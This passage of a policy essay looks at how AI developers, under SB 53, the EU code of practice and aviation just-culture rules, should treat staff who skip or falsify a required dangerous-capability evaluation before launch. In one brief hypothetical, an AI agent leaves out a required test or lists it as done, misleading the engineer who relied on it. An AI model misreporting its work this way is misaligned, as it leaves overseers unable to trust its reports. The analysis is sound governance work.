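The first public accusation under the act came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute was partly about whether the model was autonomous enough for the requirement to apply. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That is a good argument against a company that wrote its own rule, but it would be a poor one against an engineer who had to apply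 it, because Reason treats an unintelligible procedure as a fault in the system. Stelling and colleagues also think it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company that it has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the reporter monthly updates. An evaluator clearly qualifies for protection, but a product manager who watched her drop a test may not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

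New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, penalises companies rather than individuals, with up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on the state's general labour law for protection.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models are subject to the AI Act and can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Act's fines for these developers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company again pays them. The code's chapter on safety and security covers launch pressure more directly than either American law. Signatories agree to promote "a healthy risk culture", in which, among other things, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and evaluators have enough independence and the right incentives to discourage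 excessive risk-taking. The code also treats anonymous staff surveys as evidence, so a company can use them to check whether people feel safe speaking up.

The code's commitment against retaliation is narrower. It protects workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, meaning risks on a very large scale, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

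OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, has a chapter on assigning responsibility for managing risk. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. Companies now have legal reasons to decide who is responsible for each step, which should make it easier to find out who skipped one.

### What aviation promises the reporter

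European aviation law requires more reporting than any of these texts. EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others to report specified safety events, usually within 72 hours. These include near-misses and other events that did no harm. Under SB 53, a company has to tell the state only about "critical safety incidents", and a skipped test that led to nothing wouldn't normally be one.

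The regulation defines just culture in almost the same words as EUROCONTROL's manifesto, including the exclusion of wilful violations. Its protections are more precise than the definition:

- **Against the employer.** An organisation may not subject staff to any "prejudice" on the basis of what a reporter has supplied. This covers the reporter and anyone else named in the report.
- **Against the state.** Governments should not bring proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent" breaches of the law that they learn of only through these reports. National criminal law can still override this.
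- **In other proceedings.** If someone opens a disciplinary or administrative case under national law, they may not use the report against the reporter or the people it names.

These protections don't cover wilful misconduct. They also don't cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The second exception is close to Reason's recklessness, except that the risk has to be obvious and the person doesn't have to have noticed it. Whether a mechanic who knowingly signs for a bolt he hasn't inspected is protected depends largely on whether "wilful misconduct" covers every deliberate shortcut or only those the person knew were seriously wrong.

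The regulation partly settles who draws that line. Each organisation must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on how it will apply just culture. Each country must name a body to which employees can complain if their employer breaks the promise. This might reassure Dekker more than the definition does. Adrian Cojoc makes a similar point about ROMATSA, the Romanian air traffic service, in a foreword to EUROCONTROL's magazine. He thinks staff come to trust a reporting system by watching how the organisation investigates what they disclose and whom it holds responsible.

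### The engineer who reports herself

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds, two days after a launch, that she forgot to start a required test, and she tells her manager. If she worked in aviation, her employer couldn't discipline her on the basis of that report, because a lapse is neither wilful misconduct nor disregard of an obvious risk. American pilots who report to NASA have a similar assurance.

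AI rules only indirectly protect the engineer who reports that she missed a test, because they are mostly meant for people who report others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, defines whistleblower protections as safeguards for people who report "misconduct, illegal activities, fraud, or other wrongdoing" in an organisation. The engineer is reporting her own mistake and needs to know what will happen to her for it.

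SB 53 gives some protection to an employee who reports that she forgot a safety test. If her job is to assess dangerous capabilities, and she reasonably believes that the missing test put the company in breach of its framework, her report to a manager with authority over her is a protected disclosure. The company may not punish her for the report, though it may still punish her for forgetting the test. If she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That would be hard to prove if colleagues who forgot tests and didn't report it had kept their jobs. However, she would have to go to court to use this protection.

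The other texts protect her less. The EU code's promise covers information given to the authorities, and she has told only her manager. The EU's general whistleblower directive leaves a reporter liable under ordinary law for anything she did that wasn't necessary to reveal the breach, which plainly includes forgetting the test. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban retaliation for reporting, but OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action against someone *because* she used the policy, so the ban doesn't rule out punishing her for the lapse itself. Her best protection there is probably that OpenAI counts only "intentional" violations of safety policy as misconduct, though that limit wasn't designed for people who report themselves.

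Research on whistleblowers has the same emphasis. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and recommends that an AI programme pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them report anonymously. Payment makes sense for someone who risks a career to reveal an employer's fraud, but paying an engineer to report that she forgot a test would be strange. Anonymity also suits her badly, because the company needs to talk to her to learn how she missed the test, and in a small team everyone may know whose job it was.

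Her report may also expose the company to a penalty. Under SB 53, it may be evidence of a violation, for which the state can collect up to $1 million, and the act doesn't promise a lower penalty to a developer that finds and discloses its own breach. European aviation rules protect the reporter and also ask governments to limit enforcement, so a truthful report does less harm to both the reporter and the company. Without that restraint, a manager who hears about the missing test has a reason to wish she hadn't reported it.

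Outside auditors could find out how companies treat employees who report their own mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover safety culture and safety decisions, with access to internal records and staff interviews. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its framework, but limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that brief could confirm that the reporting channel exists without learning whether anyone has used it to report their own mistake, or what happened to them. An aviation company must consult its staff and then write down how it will treat such a person. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires AI developers to do this.

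## How should an AI developer treat staff who skip an evaluation before a launch?

To write a policy for staff who skip an evaluation, an AI developer could start with one invented case and vary the reason the evaluation didn't happen. Suppose a company's safety framework requires it to test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and one engineer is responsible for the test. The company releases a model on a Thursday, and the following Monday a colleague finds that nobody ran the test. No one has reported any harm, but without the test no one knows whether the model is dangerous.

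The table applies each method's published rules to seven possible reasons for skipping the evaluation. Reason, Marx and Dekker have not judged a case like this themselves. Reason meant his decision tree for acts that contributed to an accident or near miss, so it fits a skipped evaluation only loosely. Dekker's checklist fits better because it covers potential as well as actual harm.

| Why the test is missing | Reason's tree | Marx's algorithm | The restorative questions |
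|---|---|---|---|
| She forgot it, and the checklist was unclear | Blameless error, if colleagues could have missed it too | Human error: console her and fix the checklist | She explains how she missed it, and the checklist's owner rewrites it |
| She thought an earlier model's result carried over | Blameless error, or possible negligent error if no competent colleague could have thought so | Human error if she thought she had met the rule, at-risk behaviour if she knew she hadn't | She warns other teams that may have assumed the same |
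| Her manager told her to ship | Probably a system-induced violation, with a separate verdict on the manager | Usually at-risk behaviour by her; at-risk or reckless behaviour by the manager | The manager owes the explanation, and she may need protection |
| She knew the rule and skipped the test to make the date | Possible reckless violation, or system-induced if the schedule left no time | At-risk if she thought the danger slight, reckless if she saw it | She and whoever set the date answer to the people who relied on the test |
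| She skipped it and recorded it as done | Possible reckless violation, for the skipping and again for the record | Usually reckless | She must tell the truth before anyone can repair anything |
| She relied on an AI agent that left it out | Blameless or possible negligent error, for not checking | Human error or at-risk behaviour | The team checks the agent's other work, and whoever gave it the job explains why |
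| She had a documented waiver | No unsafe act by her; the waiver needs judging | Justifiable, if the waiver was sound | Whoever granted it owes outsiders an explanation |

### An old result for a new model

An engineer who skips an evaluation because they honestly think last spring's result covers this autumn's model has made a mistake, not a slip. American Airlines' maintenance division, whose policy the Flight Safety Foundation reprints, uses Marx's algorithm and counts mistakes, like slips and lapses, as human error. ECRI gives a very similar hospital example, in which a nurse programs a new infusion pump using the directions for an older one. On either account, a manager should console the engineer.

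The same belief can also be convenient. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX, where it worked differently in important ways. A panel could ask the engineer whether she would have applied the old result to the new model if the earlier model had failed. If she would have insisted on a new test, she was picking the evidence that suited the launch.

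Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding in an outside audit should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A developer could do the same with its own evaluations. Each result would name the model version it covers and how much further training would invalidate it, so an engineer with a deadline wouldn't have to judge whether it still applied.

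### Skipping the test to make the date

Reason's tree puts the engineer who knowingly skipped the test in his grey area, and her position there depends on whether the rule was workable. If the test takes five days and the schedule left two, she couldn't follow the rule and also ship on Thursday. Whether the violation was "necessary", in Reason's sense, depends on what the job was. She had to skip the test if the job was to ship on Thursday, but not if it was to ship a tested model, because she could have said that the date had to move. A panel should therefore find out whether she asked for more time, and what happened to other people who had asked.

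Marx would judge the engineer by whether she saw the danger. *Just Culture Guide* (2017), a flowchart in the same tradition, separates at-risk from reckless behaviour by asking whether the employee had a "good faith, but mistaken belief" that the risk was insignificant or justifiable. That is hard to answer for a skipped test, because the engineer couldn't know how dangerous the model was without running it. But she knew how the previous model had scored and roughly how much more capable the new one was. If the previous model scored far below the level of concern, she may have had decent grounds for thinking the risk was small. If it came close, she was gambling, which is how Marx describes recklessness in his slides. It would be worst if she skipped the test because she feared the result.

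ECRI's outward signs of recklessness could mislead a panel here. ECRI says that people who take risks without recognising them usually mean to help patients, colleagues or the organisation, while reckless people put themselves first. An engineer who drops a test to save a launch is helping her colleagues and her employer, so by this sign her conduct is at-risk rather than reckless. Helping a hospital usually helps its patients too, but in the week of a launch an AI company's interests can conflict with those of the people its model might harm, so her wish to help the launch shouldn't count in her favour.

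For a first offence, coaching seems right if the engineer didn't hide that she had skipped the evaluation and had good reason to think the danger was slight. If she had reason to expect a bad result, a sanction is fair. Marx thought a hospital could treat skipping the surgical time-out as reckless once it had taught staff why the step matters, provided it acted on every breach. A developer could make future cases easier to judge by doing the same with dangerous-capability tests. It should also give staff a quick way to ask for a waiver, because an engineer who could have had an answer within the hour has little excuse for deciding alone.

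### A false record

Recording the test as done is a separate unsafe act, and Reason's tree treats it either too harshly or too leniently. The engineer intended her colleagues to believe the test had happened. If the panel counts that as an intended harm, the tree groups her with saboteurs. If it doesn't, the tree puts her in the same grey area as someone who skipped the test openly. Marx's example of the technologist who forged a colleague's initials is a better guide. He considered the technologist more culpable than the phlebotomist whose error injured a patient.

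A false entry hides the skipped evaluation, which a colleague might have noticed if the entry had been blank. Whoever chose the model's safeguards relied on that entry, and the company now has to doubt every other result the engineer has recorded. The false entry is also some evidence that she knew skipping the evaluation was wrong, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who thought the shortcut harmless might still lie for fear of punishment.

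The panel needs to know exactly what she recorded. If everyone on the team ticks the whole list at the end of the day without checking, her tick is like the unchecked signatures in the hangar, and the team's practice needs attention first. Marking a test complete so that the release software will proceed is deliberate deception, even if she planned to run the test overnight. Inventing a score is far worse and hard to do by accident.

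Dismissal or permanent removal from safety testing is proportionate for someone who invents a score, even if the late test shows that the model is harmless. Dekker warns in his checklist that dismissal hinders the other restorative goals and can take hard-won lessons out of the organisation. This is a strong reason for keeping the engineer who forgot. But an evaluator's job is to produce results that other people can trust, and an apology alone can't restore that trust. Someone who invented a score might still be able to do other work at the company.

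### Orders, agents and waivers

If an engineer skipped the test because her manager told her to ship, and he had the authority to waive it, she could reasonably treat his instruction as a waiver. He was then at fault for not recording the waiver, and may also be at fault for the decision itself. If he lacked that authority and she knew it, both of them broke the rule. His order still excuses her a good deal unless the danger was obvious, but she could be expected to tell someone other than him.

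Consoling, coaching and punishing don't work on an AI agent, so the panel can only judge the people around it. If the agent listed the skipped test as done, it misled the engineer much as it would have misled her colleagues. If its report left the test out and she didn't read the report, the panel should ask whether the procedure required her to check and whether her peers do. ECRI's account of drift applies here too, because people learn not to check an agent that has run the tests correctly fifty times. The people who let it run required tests without an independent check probably bear more responsibility than she does. The company should also recheck every release the agent handled, because it may repeat the omission wherever it gets similar instructions.

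The engineer with a documented waiver did nothing wrong. The *Just Culture Guide* calls this a "justifiable choice", which applies when the organisation believes that the benefits acceptably outweighed the risk. But this lets the organisation judge its own trade-off. Kroll and colleagues describe a stricter practice in site reliability engineering, where leaders agree in advance how much failure a service can have before launches of new features stop. Leaders can often override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a post-mortem. Waiving a biological-weapons test should be at least as hard. The waiver should have a named signatory with the authority to grant it, a written reason, an expiry date and a later review. A document written after the release shouldn't count as a waiver.

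### What the company should do on the Monday

Published proposals for AI developers cover only part of this. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that "Blame is the enemy of safety" to AI, and recommends Dekker's work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers build a "speak-up culture" and says that aviation often calls this a just culture. But a speak-up culture is only half of Reason's definition, because it protects people who raise problems without saying which behavior is unacceptable in people who cause them.

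The following procedure therefore borrows from aviation, hospitals and employment law as well as the AI proposals. Applying it to skipped evaluations is an inference, and no developer is known to have tried all of it.

1. Run the missing evaluation at once, or withdraw the model until someone has.
2. Let one group find out what happened and another decide on discipline.
3. Protect people who promptly report their own lapses.
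4. Bring in peers from outside the launch team.
5. Judge the manager's decisions by the same questions.
6. Let the person answer the case and appeal.
7. Publish the findings without names.

The company should run the skipped evaluation before it investigates why staff skipped it, because people outside the company bear the risk in the meantime. According to Reason, crews on American aircraft carriers hold an inquiry immediately after any error. If the test takes a day and the previous model was far from dangerous, the company might leave the new model available during the test. Otherwise it should withdraw the model. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download can't withdraw it, so it has even more reason to run the evaluation before release.

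Running the test late also gives the company an unusual chance to avoid outcome bias. The result has no bearing on what the engineer knew at the time, and the company can keep it from the panel until the panel has reached its verdict on her. After a plane crash, by contrast, everyone on the panel already knows the outcome.

Separating the investigators from the disciplinary panel makes it easier for the engineer to talk. At British Airways, if a flight recorder showed a serious event, a pilots' union representative discussed it with the crew, and management didn't learn who they were. A developer's safety investigators could likewise promise not to pass on what she tells them, except in cases on a short published list, such as invented results. The disciplinary panel then has to gather its own evidence, which takes longer, but test logs and release records should make this easier than in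 most workplaces.

### Reporting your own missed test

Marx complained, in a passage Reason quotes, that aviation had so many amnesty schemes that an employee "needs to be a lawyer" to know whether it was safe to come forward. A developer's rule should fit in a sentence or two. For instance, the developer could promise not to discipline anyone who reports missing or skipping a required test within three days of realising it, unless they falsified a record or had reason to think the model dangerous. Three days matches the usual European limit for aviation reports, though a shorter limit might suit a model already in public use.

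Unlike the American waiver for pilots, this rule would protect some people who skip an evaluation deliberately. The argument for going further than the waiver is that the company most needs to hear about deliberate shortcuts, since they are likely to be widespread and the logs don't explain them. The rule should probably protect each person only once, so that an engineer can't deliberately skip an evaluation before every launch and stay protected by reporting it each time.

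Staff also need to know what to report. Reason describes a Swedish workplace where a new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions for improvement but didn't significantly reduce accidents. After staff were trained to recognise and interpret critical incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56 per cent, although accidents were no less frequent. At an AI company, people could reasonably disagree about whether a test counts as missed if someone ran it on an earlier version of the model or gave the model too little time.

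Reports should include the reporter's name, at least at first. Chappell and O'Leary, specialists whose work Reason relies on, point out that analysts can't question an anonymous reporter, that some managers dismiss anonymous reports as the work of troublemakers, and that small companies can hardly guarantee anonymity anyway. NASA's solution is to contact the reporter and then remove the identifying details.

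### Peers and managers with a stake in the launch

Peers can best judge whether the checklist was unclear or the schedule impossible. Those on the launch team are poor judges, because they wanted the same launch date and may have taken the same shortcut.

Choosing panel members from outside the team helps less than it would at an airline. Even a large AI company may have only a few people who understand a biological-weapons evaluation. They have probably worked together, and if they own shares, they all gain from a successful launch. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. A developer could apply similar rules to its panels and include at least one evaluator from outside the company, bound by confidentiality. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic without independence, information,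 protection or influence may provide only the appearance of scrutiny, so the outside evaluator needs to see the records and have a vote.

If the peers say they would have done the same, the panel shouldn't simply close the case. Under the algorithm at UMMS, the Maryland hospital group, managers should then consider system failure and "pervasive cultural drift". At an AI company, that would mean checking earlier releases for the same gap.

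The panel should ask the manager the same questions as the engineer, including what he knew about the missing test, whether he could have moved the date or told someone who could, and whether a comparable manager would have done so. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, senior management makes the major decisions on risk, while people several levels below create and notice it. An inquiry that examines only the engineer will miss most of the decisions that mattered.

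Judging a skipped evaluation fairly is hardest when the chief executive set the launch date, because everyone on an internal panel works for him. Anthropic's earlier framework partly addressed this problem. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company committed to a process for bringing reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct to board members. A developer could extend this process to cover the chief executive and anyone else who approves releases. Directors also have reasons to want a launch, so an outside assessor should see the case file as well. These measures make it harder for judges with a stake in the outcome to suppress a case, but they don't remove that stake.

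### A hearing, an appeal and a public account

English employment tribunals can find a dismissal unfair when the employee had no proper hearing. In *Zen Internet Limited v Paul Stobart* (2025), the company had dismissed its chief executive because its founder no longer believed he could make it profitable. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that no particular step is compulsory in every dismissal for lack of capability. But it upheld the finding that this one was unfair, because the company had followed no formal process, had not let him put his case to the board and had given him no appeal.

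The airline Flybe lost a similar case after dismissing a pilot whose anxiety it believed put flights at risk. Mondaq's *Dismissal of pilot with anxiety related sickness absences* reports that the tribunal said it would "tread carefully" on airline safety, where the company knew far more than the tribunal. But the chief operating officer, who really made the decision, had never met the pilot or seen the latest medical reports. The manager who heard the appeal had been involved earlier, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Pilot with a fear of flying unfairly dismissed*. In the Employment Tribunals' *Guest v Flybe Limited*, the judge estimated a two-thirds chance that a fair process would also have ended in dismissal.

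Most of the largest AI developers are American and mostly outside English law, but the reasons for giving staff a hearing apply anywhere. The engineer is often the only person who knows why the test is missing. She should receive the allegations in writing, with dates, meet the person who will decide, and be able to appeal to someone who took no part. Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says he received no such details.

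Publishing the findings helps other developers avoid the same gap. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers share more information about incidents, including through shared channels such as central databases. NASA's aviation scheme shares its lessons in a newsletter with an estimated readership of over 100,000. O'Leary and Chappell say that hiding a reporter's identity at a national level means removing the date, flight number and airline as well as the name.

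That would be difficult in AI, because so few companies release the most capable models that readers could often guess which launch an account described. A body that collected reports from several developers and published them in batches would hide individuals better. Over time, panels applying the substitution test could also search these reports for other competent evaluators who had made the same error, instead of imagining what a colleague might have done.

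### When one failure could be a catastrophe

A critic could accept all this for ordinary software and still think that skipping a biological-weapons test is too serious to forgive. The best-known legal authority for that view is Lord Denning's judgment in *Alidair Ltd v Taylor*, a case about an airline pilot. The Court of Appeal decided the case in October 1977, though Reason dates it to 1978.

In September 1975, a pilot named Taylor landed a Vickers Viscount so hard at Guernsey, in fine weather, that it bounced and collapsed onto its nose. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the airline lost the aircraft. A board of inquiry under an independent chairman blamed a lack of flying knowledge and an error of judgement, and the airline dismissed him. An industrial tribunal found the dismissal unfair because the inquiry had relied on hearsay and given Taylor too little opportunity to state his case,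 among other faults. The appeal tribunal reversed that decision, and the Court of Appeal agreed that one misjudgement could be reason enough for an airline to dismiss a pilot, according to Brightmine's *Taylor v Alidair Ltd*.

The case gives the critic only limited support. The court had to decide whether the airline acted reasonably in dismissing Taylor, and keeping him might have been reasonable too. The airline dismissed him because it doubted his ability, not as a punishment, and two or three colleagues had raised concerns about his flying a month or two before. An engineer who misses a line on an unclear checklist has given no such reason to doubt her competence. The Court of Appeal also refused in 1981 to extend the case to a probationary teacher, pointing out that Taylor's case involved the safety of many people, according to Brightmine's *Inner London Education Authority v Lloyd*.

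An AI developer could fairly say that its case involves many more people's safety. Employers can still dismiss people for one serious breach, as in Personnel Today's example of a cleaner who wore headphones while cleaning the outside of a train. But the cleaner broke a strict rule with an obvious purpose, which is closer to deliberately skipping an evaluation than to forgetting one.

Reason argues that the "one failure" rule ignores how common error is, the circumstances that promote it and the differences between kinds of error. If one person's forgetfulness can let a dangerous AI model reach the public, the company has designed its release process badly, and the next engineer will forget things too. Dismissing the first engineer also teaches the next to keep quiet about a skipped evaluation, which leaves an untested model in use and does more harm when the stakes are higher.

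Reason's chapter describes organisations that set strict standards for work but are lenient with staff who report errors. Researchers from Berkeley found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres encouraged staff to report errors without encouraging carelessness. These organisations also discouraged learning by trial and error where small mistakes could quickly become disasters.

High stakes should still affect how a panel judges a deliberate choice. A one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone make a biological weapon is a substantial risk, but the same chance of a rude answer isn't. An engineer who knowingly skips the biological weapons evaluation therefore needs much better grounds for thinking the danger is small than one who skips a test for rudeness. If someone repeatedly forgets tests, the developer can move her to other work without blaming her, as Reason suggests for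 absent-minded pilots.

### When the test itself is poor

Dangerous-capability evaluations are new, and evaluators often disagree about what they measure. An engineer might skip one because she sincerely thinks it worthless, and she may be right. Reason's decision tree would then classify almost any skipped evaluation as a system-induced violation, because the procedure was not "correct", and almost nobody would be held responsible.

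It helps to judge the quality of the test separately from the engineer's decision to skip it without telling anyone. If the test is bad, she has a good reason to ask for a waiver or a replacement. Her low opinion of the test should reduce any sanction, especially if she had complained about it before, but other people relied on her to run it or tell them she hadn't. If she asked for a waiver or a replacement and nobody answered, most of the responsibility moves to whoever ignored her.

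Kroll and colleagues warn that safety documents can become "expensive but meaningless rituals". Punishing people for skipping a test that has become a ritual would encourage them to keep performing it. So when staff repeatedly skip the same test, a developer should treat that as information about the test. If several good teams have dropped it, they may know something that the framework's writers don't, or they may all lack the five days needed to run it.

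The substitution test is also weaker here because the field is new and has no settled practice to compare the engineer with. Panels should be more reluctant to find negligence than they would be in aviation, where the standards for a competent pilot are well established.

### Would leniency invite more skipping?

Dekker points out that any employer wants to know everything that happened but can't accept all of it. If engineers learn that confessing promptly protects them, some may skip tests they would otherwise have run.

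Threats do little to prevent forgetting, so leniency toward people who forget a test weakens deterrence very little. Leniency is a serious worry when people skip a test deliberately, because they weigh the consequences of a choice. The procedure above limits the temptation by protecting a person only once, refusing to protect false records, and requiring the company to run the test or withdraw the model anyway. An engineer who skips a test to save the launch date then gains very little, since the company may stop the launch soon afterward. But if the company never withdraws models, an engineer can skip a test, keep the launch date, and avoid punishment by confessing.

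A developer can tell whether skipping has increased by comparing the tests its framework requires with the logs of tests staff ran, much as British Airways scanned its flight recorders. If the logs show more missing tests while reports of skipping stay level, people are skipping tests and hiding it, and the protection is too generous or staff don't believe in it. If both rise, staff are being honest about a growing problem, and the schedule is the first place to look for the cause.

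Software can also prevent many of these cases. ECRI recommends "forcing functions", which make it impossible to carry on without completing a step. A release system could refuse to publish a model until it finds a test result for that exact version or a signed waiver. An engineer could then hardly skip the test by accident, the system would reject a result from an earlier version, and an AI agent's omission would stop the launch. Nearly all the remaining missing tests would involve a recorded decision by a named person, which is much easier to judge than a memory of what someone believed at the time. The danger is that overrides can become routine. By Vaught's account, nurses at Vanderbilt overrode the drug cabinet every day. A company that installs such a system should count the overrides and ask the people who grant them to explain the total.
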